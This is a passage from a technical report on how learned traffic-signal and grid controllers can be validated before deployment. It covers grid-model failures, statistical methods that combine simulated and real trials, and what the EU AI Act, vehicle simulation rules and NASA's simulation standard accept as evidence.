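NERC standard MOD-033 requires planners to compare their models with the real grid at least once every 24 months, both in normal operation and during a disturbance. If no suitable disturbance occurs in that time, they must use the next one. The standard sets no numerical tolerance, so each planner writes its own guidelines on how large a difference is unacceptable, and two planners could judge the same mismatch differently. In October 2023 the US federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write further standards for inverter-based plants, including standards on data sharing and model validation, in stages up to November 2026.

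### How far disturbances improve the models

Engineers did not build these industry models to test learned controllers. Blackouts are also a biased sample, because engineers investigate a model most closely after it has failed. These cases therefore can't show how often planning models are wrong, but they show that a model in daily use can be wrong about what matters most in an emergency, even when experts maintain it and have had no reason to doubt it over thousands of ordinary days.

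Disturbances also allow engineers to correct their models, so the models should improve with each one. The aftermath of 1996 partly supports this. Utilities used the corrected model to revise their limits on power transfers. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) describes how the western grid's coordinating body then required power plants to test their performance and update the results every five years. Without the recordings, engineers would have had much less reason to doubt the steam-turbine and direct-current models.

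In another discussion printed with the 1999 paper, John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a working group had reported nearly all of the same modelling problems some years before the outage. Kosterev and colleagues agreed that recommendations from the utilities' working groups had been "approved, but not implemented". The western grid had also broken up on 2 July 1996, less than six weeks before the August collapse. Spain had warnings too. In *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez found voltage instability in the week before the blackout. On 22 April, according to EPRI, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and some equipment disconnected.

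A corrected model also needs validation on other disturbances. Hauer asked whether the improved western model could reproduce earlier trips at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, for which recordings existed, but the published reply doesn't give a result. Such tests are especially necessary because the mix of appliances and motors that customers use changes with the weather and over the years. In slides from NASPI (2013), a North American group that promotes precise grid measurements, the presenter said that engineers could tune models of customer demand to reproduce past events, but they could predict future responses "only in principle, and not in detail".

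Learned controllers would make future disturbances less like the recorded ones. Human operators generally prefer to keep a grid in its usual layout, so most recordings come from that layout or a similar one. Marchesini and colleagues found that their successful agents tended to actively rearrange the grid. An operator could run a detailed dynamic simulation of each new layout before letting the agent use it, which would catch some of the dangers that Grid2Op omits. But if the grid had never used that layout, the operator would have no past disturbance to check the simulation against.

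## Combining simulated and real trials to decide on deployment

Someone has to decide whether a learned controller has passed enough tests before it takes over a real junction or substation. Statistical methods can combine the few real trials available with simulated ones, which may be wrong. These methods work reasonably well for estimating averages, such as mean delay, but help much less with rare accidents.

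### How much failure-free running is enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record still leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a controller runs for thirty rush hours without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in less than about 10 per cent of rush hours. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours, the engineer needs about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years at one junction, or ten months at 400 junctions if they are similar enough to pool their data. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

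In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued on these grounds that nobody can measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that, without other evidence, software that has run for t hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

Evidence from outside the trials can strengthen the case for deployment. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the assessors' confidence that a program contains no faults. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a safety guard has no fault that could give green lights to conflicting traffic, and the guard then completes a trial period without such a failure. The chance that it will complete a further period ten times as long without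 one is at least 92.7 per cent, whatever failure rate the guard would have if it did contain a fault. This reasoning suits a short hand-written rule that engineers can inspect line by line, but the same initial confidence is hard to justify for a neural network.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for Britain's Ministry of Defence, concludes that such calculations won't suit every program but support risk management when they are suitable.

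A simulator can easily supply the hours. At the speed of the cluster that trained the Lemgo policy, three million simulated hours would take about 80 days. But a clean record over those hours limits the failure rate of the simulated junction only. The expected squared error of a simulated average has two parts:

squared error = (simulator's error)² + σ²/N

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and N the number of runs. Suppose a simulator underestimates delay by 5 seconds and σ is 10 seconds. With 100 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2 seconds either side of the estimate. With 10,000 runs, it extends only 0.2 seconds. Neither interval is likely to contain the true delay, and the narrower one is more misleading because it looks more precise.

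### Searching for rare failures

Most runs in an ordinary simulation contain only uneventful traffic and provide little useful evidence. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then corrects the results for their increased frequency.

Suppose a simulated pedestrian comes into conflict with traffic only by setting off more than 12 seconds late, and that the delay before setting off is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 second. The probability of a conflict is e⁻¹², or about six in a million. Estimating it to within a standard error of 10 per cent would take about 16 million ordinary runs. An engineer can instead draw the delays from a distribution with a mean of 12 seconds, so that 37 per cent of runs end in a conflict. Each conflict then counts only in proportion to how likely its delay t was under the original distribution compared with the new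 one:

weight = e⁻ᵗ / [(1/12) e^(−t/12)]

If runs without a conflict count as zero, the expected average of these weights is again e⁻¹², but about 1,600 runs now give the same precision.

The saving is large, but the estimate still depends on the assumed distribution. If real pedestrians delay by 1.2 seconds on average instead of 1, the true probability is e⁻¹⁰, more than seven times the estimate. Rare-event estimates are especially sensitive to such errors because they depend on the extreme end of the distribution, where few measurements are available to check it.

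Matthew O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a self-driving system in 2018. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), which O'Kelly co-wrote, points out that modeling how often each situation occurs in reality is difficult, and that this can bias the resulting guarantees.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. A second learning program controls the simulator's disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it tends towards the most likely ways for the system to fail. Engineers can examine the failures it finds and try to reproduce them on a test track, but these examples don't show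 how often failures occur. The simulator's assumptions also determine which disturbances count as likely, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

For averages, a small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Researchers run the policy in the same scenario twice, once in reality and once in the simulator. For a traffic signal, the scenario could be one morning's recorded arrivals. Let Yᵢ be the real score in scenario i and Fᵢ the simulated score. With n such pairs and N further simulated runs, the combined estimate is

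estimate = average of F over the N runs + average of (Yᵢ − Fᵢ) over the n pairs

If the simulated delay averages 30 seconds over 10,000 mornings, and on 20 paired mornings the real delay averages 4 seconds longer than the simulated one, the estimate of the real average delay is 34 seconds. If F is the simulated delay and Y is the real delay, the estimate's expected value is E[F] + (E[Y] − E[F]) = E[Y], so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. This holds as long as the paired mornings are a random sample of the kind of mornings that the 10,000 runs represent.

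A poor simulator instead makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is

Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n

and unlimited simulation removes only the first term. If the real and simulated scores each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the second term is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The average of the real trials alone has variance σ²/n. The combined estimate is therefore better only if ρ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, its variance is a fifth as large, so each real trial is worth about five. At zero, the variance doubles, and the researchers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

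A weighted version avoids that penalty by adjusting how much the simulator counts:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of F over the N runs − average of F over the n pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the real trials. With unlimited simulation, the best λ is ρ times the ratio of the real standard deviation to the simulated one, which gives a variance of (1 − ρ²)σ²/n.

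| Correlation | Value of one real trial, unweighted | Value of one real trial, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In practice, researchers have to estimate λ from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues found that the usual confidence intervals for the weighted version can become less reliable as simulated runs are added, because the intervals depend on a variance that a small sample may understate.

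Both versions need real trials of the new policy, so they can shorten a pilot but can't replace it. They also help little with rare failures. When real and simulated failures are equally rare, the correlation is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces in the same scenario. To pass the 0.5 threshold, a simulator must therefore reproduce more than half of the real failures in the scenarios where they occur. If 60 paired trials contain no real or simulated failures, every difference is zero. A naive formula then implies that the simulator is perfect, although by the 3/n rule those trials can't exclude a real failure rate of nearly 5 per cent.

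### How well simulated and real scores agree

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim, their version of the paired estimate, on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They used about 120 real objects, built a 3D model of each from a single photograph, and added more than 2,000 simulated objects from an existing library. One of the two policies they evaluated had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each estimate used 60 paired trials, scored from 0 to 1.

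| Experiment | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | More than 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | More than 20% |
| General policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Judging by the variances in the first experiment, unlimited simulation could reduce the number of real trials needed by nearly half. The actual reduction was smaller, partly because SureSim's confidence intervals are designed to remain valid even for small samples, which makes them wider.

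The third experiment is the most relevant to infrastructure. The robot's average score was 0.983, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict. A controller fit for a real junction should also succeed nearly every time, which makes a high correlation harder to achieve on any measure of success or failure. The method should work better for delay, which varies from morning to morning even under a good controller.

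To get these correlations, the team used the same random seeds in both settings and replaced each simulated trial with an average over 20 slightly different starting positions. Their simulated library also differed from the real objects. The general policy averaged 0.820 on simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library. Combining the reported averages gives an estimate of 0.777, although the policy scored 0.825 on the real objects. The estimate is therefore for the library's mix of objects, but the pairs used to correct it came from a different mix. A city would make the same mistake if it used paired trials from dry spring mornings to correct a simulation of the whole year.

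The benefit varied greatly in other tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied the weighted version to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the closest distance to another vehicle at junctions, 138 paired samples gave as narrow a confidence interval as 807 real samples alone. The correlation was 0.995, probably in part because the simulated scenes came from the real drives. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), SureSim was less accurate than a plain average of the real trials. This was a hard test for SureSim, because it had only 30 pairs and 20 further simulated runs, and the researchers had not tuned it extensively. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired estimate for delicate robot tasks.

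Many published correlations instead measure whether policies or tasks with high simulated scores also have high real ones. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), the study of wall-sliding robots described earlier, needed 405 real runs, which took 40.5 hours. Its final correlation of 0.84 came from trying 22 combinations of simulator settings on the same nine policies and keeping the best, so the figure is partly a result of fitting. Even with the best settings, the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order on a measure that also rewards short paths.

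*X2Real* (2026) recreated a real robot booth in a simulator and compared one policy's simulated and real success rates across tasks. The correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks. Such a correlation can be high simply because hard tasks are hard in both settings, even if the simulator can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. In one task, the policy succeeded in 100 per cent of real attempts and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but it used different movements in each. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that correlation across policies is unstable when their real success rates are similar. It recommends measures that check the ranking directly and penalise a wrong order more when the real difference is large. The variance formula requires the correlation between individual trials of one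 policy, so none of these correlations can be used in it.

### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

Dejavu, published in November 2026, tests a new policy on real data before the policy controls the real system. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) assumes that a safe controller, the baseline, already runs that system. Engineers train the new policy in a simulator, then use records of the baseline to calculate an upper limit on the new policy's average cost, a numerical penalty for unsafe behaviour.

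The calculation uses importance sampling again, now to convert between two policies. Suppose that at some decision the baseline extends the green with probability 0.5 and the candidate would with probability 0.6. If the record shows an extension, whatever followed gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it shows a change of phase, the weight is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weights multiply over a whole run. Runs therefore count for more when the baseline happened to act as the candidate would have, and their costs include the real system's response, which an ordinary open-loop test does not capture.

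Dejavu then treats the evidence as a series of bets. Let m be the highest acceptable average cost and Y the weighted cost of one run, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1, and each run multiplies it by

1 + λ(m − Y)

where λ is a stake fixed before the run. Low costs make the capital grow. If the candidate's true average cost were m or more, the capital would not grow on average, and the chance of its ever reaching 1/α would be at most α. Once the capital reaches 20, engineers can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the candidate is within the limit. Because the guarantee covers every moment at once, they can check after each run and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

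If every run has zero cost and the stake is as large as possible without risking ruin, this test is exactly the 3/n rule. Dejavu limits the stake to half of that, so a controller with a perfect record needs about twice as many runs to pass, but a run with nonzero cost sets the test back less.

A candidate that passes replaces the baseline, and Dejavu then uses the new baseline's records to test the next candidate. Repeated testing would eventually let an unsafe policy through by chance, so Dejavu divides a fixed error allowance over an unlimited series of tests, in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. When a candidate is promoted, later tests can reuse its test's share. After a rejection, Dejavu can test the next candidate on the same records. In the experiments the allowance was 7.5 per cent, plus 2.5 per cent for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe. If the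 assumptions hold, the probability that any policy ever deployed exceeds the cost limit is therefore at most 10 per cent.

The simulator's only role is to produce candidates. If it is too optimistic, more candidates will be unsafe or barely safe. The test will usually reject the unsafe ones, and the barely safe ones will need more data. When random variation dominates, halving the margin between a candidate's cost and the limit roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. A bad simulator wastes time and real data, but it does not weaken the guarantee. However, engineers must not use the current baseline's records to train or choose the candidate that those records will test, even indirectly by recalibrating the simulator.

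Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot crossing a room with hazards, and a small grid of icy tiles. They deliberately made each training simulator too optimistic. Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu met its safety target in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly on the "production" system earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit. The production systems were also simulations, with different physical settings, so the experiments tested the statistics but not performance on a real installation.

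The method also needs a lot of data. In the running-robot task, the cost limit was less than 2 per cent of the weighted cost's possible range. At that scale, even a candidate with no cost would need about 430 runs to pass the first test. If each run took one rush hour each weekday, the test would take about 1.7 years.

Another weakness is that Dejavu caps the multiplied weights, at about 2.7 in the experiments. The guarantee assumes that the weights never reach this cap. If they do, the calculation understates the candidate's cost, which can make an unsafe candidate look safe. On average, the weights kept 98 per cent of their total on the icy grid but only 80 per cent in the running-robot task, so the assumption failed in that task. The deployed policies were still safe when Tangri and Calliess measured their costs directly, but an operator would not have that check before deployment. The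 cap would also be a problem for a traffic signal that makes thousands of decisions in a rush hour, since the weights would reach it after about 100 decisions that are each 1 per cent more likely under the candidate.

### Approval from simulated runs alone

Two other methods from 2026 use only simulated trials to estimate the probability that a controller is safe. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, tested policies that land a simplified two-dimensional craft. A safe landing must meet limits on position, speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Before testing, they treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S safe and F unsafe landings, the success rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which gives the probability q that the rate is at least 95 per cent. After a minimum of 30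 landings, the rule approves the policy if q is at least 0.95, rejects it if q is at most 0.05, and otherwise continues testing, up to 100 landings.

One policy landed safely 95.7 per cent of the time, enough to pass a simple comparison with the 95 per cent requirement. But its q was only 0.57, and after 100 landings the decision was still to continue. A policy with a 99 per cent success rate reached a q of 0.96 and was approved. Further training didn't always help. One policy's success rate fell from 94.1 to 87.2 per cent after another million training steps, so an approval applies only to the exact version tested.

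With no failures, the rule approves a policy after 58 landings, close to the 60 that the 3/n rule requires for a 5 per cent failure rate. With one early failure, it requires 92. The paper reports an approval after 74 landings, which doesn't fit the published rule. Checking after every landing gives a policy several chances to pass, so one with a true success rate just under 95 per cent would have nearly an 8 per cent chance of approval within 100 landings. Jiang and Yang leave measuring such false approvals to future work.

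Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, build testing into training. Their program trains a policy, then tests it on new, randomly drawn starting conditions and disturbances to look for violations of the safety limits. It adds any violations to the training set and resumes training. When a round of tests finds none, they conclude with 99 per cent confidence that violations occur in at most 1 per cent of scenarios. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, this conclusion requires 459 trials without a violation. The program then widens the range of starting conditions and repeats the process.

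The final policies worked on a real cart that balances a pole and on a real four-rotor drone, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. A conventional drone controller with a mathematical proof of stability failed in the fan's wind because the proof relied on a simplified model of the drone. Drone policies from the first stage of training failed to complete the course in a second, more detailed simulator, although they had passed the same statistical certification check over a narrower range of conditions.

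The 99 per cent confidence applies to a single round of checks. If the program tried 50 policies that were each slightly too dangerous, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 39 per cent. This is another form of the simulation optimisation bias, and Dejavu's shared error allowance is designed to prevent it. The 1 per cent limit is also loose for infrastructure. If each scenario were a weekday rush hour, the limit would allow two or three violations a year.

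### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule and all of these methods require independent trials, but successive mornings at a junction share weather, roadworks and school terms. If results from mornings in the same week have a correlation of 0.5, then 60 mornings over 12 weeks give as much information about the average as 20 independent ones. Trials at different junctions may also be dependent. If 400 junctions run the same policy, a fault that appears when the clocks change could affect all of them on the same night, so they aren't 400 separate trials of that fault. Researchers can make simulated runs independent by drawing new conditions for each run, but this doesn't make the real trials independent.

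The methods also assume that the system stays the same. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run continuously, without the fresh starts their proof requires, and that their behaviour changes over time. A learned controller may itself cause such a change (the Lucas critique again), and reweighting the old records doesn't correct for this. If the baseline occasionally holds a side road on red for longer than usual, the records show how drivers react that morning, but not how they would react after a month of longer reds. A policy could therefore pass the test and still exceed its cost limit once drivers have adapted.

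Dejavu needs a safe baseline that sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. Most junctions and grids already have a working controller that could serve as the baseline, but it may not vary its actions enough. A fixed-time signal, for example, always does the same thing at the same point in its cycle, so its records contain no information about any other choice. An authority could add small random changes to the length of each green, within the limits of the safety guard, and record the results. It could then test candidates that differ slightly from the present signal and move towards a better policy in steps. This is harder on a power grid, because operators would need strong evidence of safety before choosing an unfamiliar layout at random, and the records were supposed to provide that evidence.

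## What regulators and standards accept as evidence from simulation

No regulator appears to have decided how accurate a simulator must be for its results to support the approval of a learned traffic or grid controller. The EU's AI Act covers many such controllers and requires suppliers to test them, but largely lets suppliers choose the tests. The rules for automated vehicles and NASA's standard for simulations are much more detailed, and a city could borrow from both.

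### Testing under the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act (reproduced by SpringLex, 2024) lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires suppliers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have fixed in advance. Tests in real-world conditions are optional, so the article does not rule out relying on simulation alone. It does not specify what the thresholds should be or how good a simulator has to be.

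Suppose a supplier chooses to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a pedestrian will wait more than three minutes in fewer than one rush hour in a thousand. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3,000 rush hours without such a wait, or about 12 years of weekday mornings at one junction. In practice the evidence would have to come from a simulator or from many junctions at once. The supplier would also judge whether the evidence was good enough, because among the systems in Annex III, the Act provides an outside assessor only for biometric ones.

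These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for AI in products such as lifts start on 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

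A system on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model, so a supplier that installs one signal controller in 2027 could keep selling that model without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were exempt until then. That deadline should cover most traffic signals, but perhaps not the equipment of privately owned grid companies.

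The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change of design. Further training made one of Jiang and Yang's landing policies markedly worse, yet a supplier might treat retraining on new traffic counts as routine maintenance.

### Whether a signal controller is a safety component

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or service efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

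Suppliers of learned signal controllers could therefore argue that neither the policy nor its safety guard is subject to the high-risk duties. They could say that the policy's purpose is to reduce delay, and that a faulty policy can only make people wait because the guard blocks every dangerous request. The guard does protect people, but it may not count as AI, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and engineers write the guard's rules by hand.

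By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification include AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights among their examples of high-risk systems, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Commission says the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

The suppliers' argument is also factually weak. A policy can satisfy every rule in the guard and still keep a side road on red until drivers lose patience and cross anyway. A supplier would need evidence about how drivers behave to show that such failures are harmless. The argument is even harder to make for an agent that rearranges a power grid, because a bad layout can contribute to a blackout.

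### Permission for a trial on the street

The AI Act requires no permission for work in a simulator. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as testing outside "a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". A hardware-in-the-loop test in a laboratory is therefore exempt, while a trial that controls real signals is not. It is less clear whether an open-loop test on live data counts as a real-world test.

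artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* sets out the procedure for trials outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. The supplier sends a test plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The trial may last six months, and the supplier can extend it by another six after notifying the authority. The supplier must also register the trial, and activeMind.legal reproduces the separate registration rule for critical infrastructure.

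A year is long enough to measure delay or the accuracy of warnings, but measuring the effect on crashes would take at least six years on a road like I-24. A supplier would therefore have to put the controller into service before having direct evidence of that effect, and keep collecting data afterwards.

Two other conditions in the article are hard to apply to a road junction. Subjects of the test must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act defines a subject as someone who "participates" in the test. If that included every passing driver, no city could run a trial. An operator can reverse a green light within seconds, but can't call back a driver who has already entered the junction on it.

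### The credibility rules for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators have gone further in accepting simulation, because manufacturers can't drive through every dangerous situation on a test track. In 2021, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules presented a framework that combines simulation with track tests, tests on public roads, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. The French research project PRISSMA used the framework in its work on evaluating AI-based driving systems. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulation, even though the driver remains responsible for the vehicle.

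EU law has similar rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking. In March 2026 the Commission amended it, adding a new figure to the part on traffic scenarios among other changes. The original text has a separate part on simulation, which requires the manufacturer to write a "simulation handbook" on the following subjects.

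The manufacturer states the simulation's purpose, its assumptions and the scenarios it covers. It must also justify how far it will let simulated results differ from real ones. The assessment then sets the limits within which the simulator may support approval.

The handbook records which input data the manufacturer used to calibrate and validate the models, how good those data were, and whether they cover everything the simulator represents.

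*Verification* is a check that the program solves its own equations correctly. The manufacturer estimates numerical errors, such as those caused by the length of the time step. It also searches for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour and finds which parameters affect the results most.

To validate the simulation, the manufacturer compares simulated and real results using measures and thresholds chosen during the earlier analysis. The approval authority may run its own physical tests.

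The manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and works out how these uncertainties together affect the results. If the combined effect is large, the manufacturer adds a safety margin. The regulation suggests estimating the structural uncertainty by comparing different ways of modelling the same thing.

To meet the management requirements, the manufacturer must keep every software version that produced evidence for approval, link each result to its version and settings, and make sure that runs that involve randomness can be repeated exactly. It must also explain why it trusts the skills of the people who validated and used the simulator.

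The regulation sets no general limit for acceptable error. Manufacturers propose their own thresholds and the authority examines their reasons, which works only if its staff can judge them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on the credibility assessment.

After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on how the vehicles perform and show that their performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. None of the accounts of the Beijing signal systems included such a comparison between forecast and outcome.

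### A SUMO study measured against the rules

Nobody has to write a simulation handbook for a traffic signal, but filling one in for a typical SUMO study shows how far research papers fall short of what a vehicle authority would expect. The Kuwait study is a good example because it was more realistic than many.

| Item in the handbook | What the study could enter |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | Average delay at one junction, on weekdays and weekends |
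| Input data | Real layout and hourly counts, but unverified shares of turning traffic |
| Calibration of drivers | Blank: identical cars with SUMO's default behaviour |
| Random variation | Five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.07 seconds |
| Sensitivity to parameters | Demand 15 per cent higher and lower, but no variation in driver behaviour |
| Validation against the street | Blank: nobody compared queues, discharge rates or delays with measurements |
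| Uncertainty in the model's structure | Blank: no second simulator or different car-following rule |
| Safety margin | Blank |

Most papers would probably also leave the rows for numerical error and the team's qualifications blank. The omissions are understandable, because the researchers were comparing control methods rather than applying for approval, but the blank rows include the ones that matter most for deployment.

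Filling in the blanks could change the conclusion considerably. The study's policy reduced average delay from 41.5 seconds to 27.2, a difference of 14.3 seconds. Suppose a comparison with the street showed that simulated delays are typically wrong by 4 seconds (one standard deviation), and that the errors for the two controllers have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the error in the difference is then

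4² + 4² − 2 × 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 16

so its standard deviation is also 4 seconds. The 95 per cent range for the true saving is 14.3 ± 7.8 seconds, or from about 16 to 53 per cent of the original delay. A city could still conclude that the policy reduces delay, but it couldn't promise the published 34 per cent. Adding the variation between seeds would make no visible difference to this range.

A team could fill several of the blank rows within a few weeks by filming the stop line, measuring how quickly queues clear, and repeating the study with a different car-following rule. Validation is the hardest row to fill, because the only street data available before a trial come from the old signals.

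### NASA's grades

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests the program was based on. The standard makes that kind of extrapolation harder to overlook.

The first edition of NASA's standard, from 2008, grades a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors: verification, validation, quality of the inputs, uncertainty of the results, robustness of the results, history of use, management, and the qualifications of the people involved. NASA has since revised the standard twice, most recently in 2024, and changed some of the factors. The 2008 grades for validation show how the scale works. The examples for a signal controller are one possible interpretation of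 those grades.

| Grade | Evidence required | Possible example for a signal controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | SUMO with default settings and no checks |
| 1 | The underlying model agrees with simple reference cases | Simulated cars stop within realistic distances |
| 2 | Results agree with experiments or other simulations on small parts of the problem | Two simulators agree on how one queue clears |
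| 3 | Results agree with experiments on the problem of interest | The simulator predicts the effect of a trial change in green times |
| 4 | Results agree with data from the real system in operation | The simulator predicts delays under the learned controller on the street |

On this reading, no simulator can score a 4 for a new controller before deployment, but one could score a 3 if the city first experiments with its existing signals.

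NASA's standard sets no universal pass mark. The rigour it requires depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision relies on the simulation. The EU vehicle rules use the same two criteria to decide which tools need a full credibility assessment. NASA's standard also requires analysts to report any warnings the program produced and any limits they exceeded. For a SUMO study, that would mean reporting emergency braking and teleported vehicles as well as the average delay.

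### Advice for operators of industrial equipment

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as power grids and water treatment. The guidance is voluntary and deals more with operating AI safely and securely than with proving its performance in advance.

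The agencies' guidance advises operators to test AI away from the live system before relying on it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards because its accuracy can decline as conditions change. Operators should be able to bypass the AI and return to conventional or manual control, and should include AI failures in their emergency plans. People remain responsible for safety and need to keep their skills in practice so that they can take over. The agencies are especially wary of letting large language models make safety decisions.

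How to apply the advice on human oversight depends on how often the controller acts. The Jiangsu voltage controller proposes new settings every five minutes, so a person could review each proposal. The Lemgo policy makes a request every second, which is too often for anyone to check each one. Oversight at a junction therefore has to consist of a guard that limits every action, an alarm when something looks wrong, and a fallback timing plan that an operator can switch on. A simulator is a good place to test the changeover to that plan, because engineers can cut off the policy at the worst moment of the rush hour and measure how long the queues take to recover.

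### How far simulation can replace real tests

The EU rules for automated vehicles treat simulation as a supplement to track tests. A manufacturer still has to pass physical tests, such as following a braking vehicle and reacting to one that cuts in. Simulation covers the many variations there is no time to try on a track, and the authority can use the physical tests to detect an inaccurate simulator.

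Ordinary vehicle approval allows simulation to replace some physical tests. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lists these tests, which include checks on the dimensions of steps and handholds and on the dimensions and strength of certain protective structures. The *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* require the manufacturer to supply a mathematical model complex enough for the structure and the rule in question. American aviation guidance also allows a validated computer model to replace some crash tests of aircraft seats, mainly for variants of a seat that has already been tested. In these cases the result depends on geometry and well-understood mechanics, and the new design is close to one that engineers have measured. A learned controller meets neither condition if its results depend on how people react to unfamiliar signals.

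Nuclear regulators rely on simulation because nobody can stage a reactor accident to see what happens. In guidance from 2005, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells developers to rank physical processes by how much they matter in an accident and to check their programs against experiments, many of them at reduced scale. This approach is a better precedent for power grids than the vehicle rules, because a grid operator can't stage a blackout either. But the nuclear industry has run the supporting experiments for decades, and most simulators used to train grid controllers have no comparable experiments behind them.

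Simulation alone may be enough for changes with minor consequences. Engineers already retime signals using software, often with no formal trial, because a poor plan only delays drivers and is easy to reverse. The same reasoning could apply to a learned policy that is allowed to lengthen or shorten each green by five seconds within the existing sequence. It is much weaker for a policy that can reorder the phases outside a school, even though researchers might call both "adaptive signal control". The consequences depend on what the policy can do and who uses the junction, so an authority should establish both before deciding how much testing to require.

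### What the rules leave open

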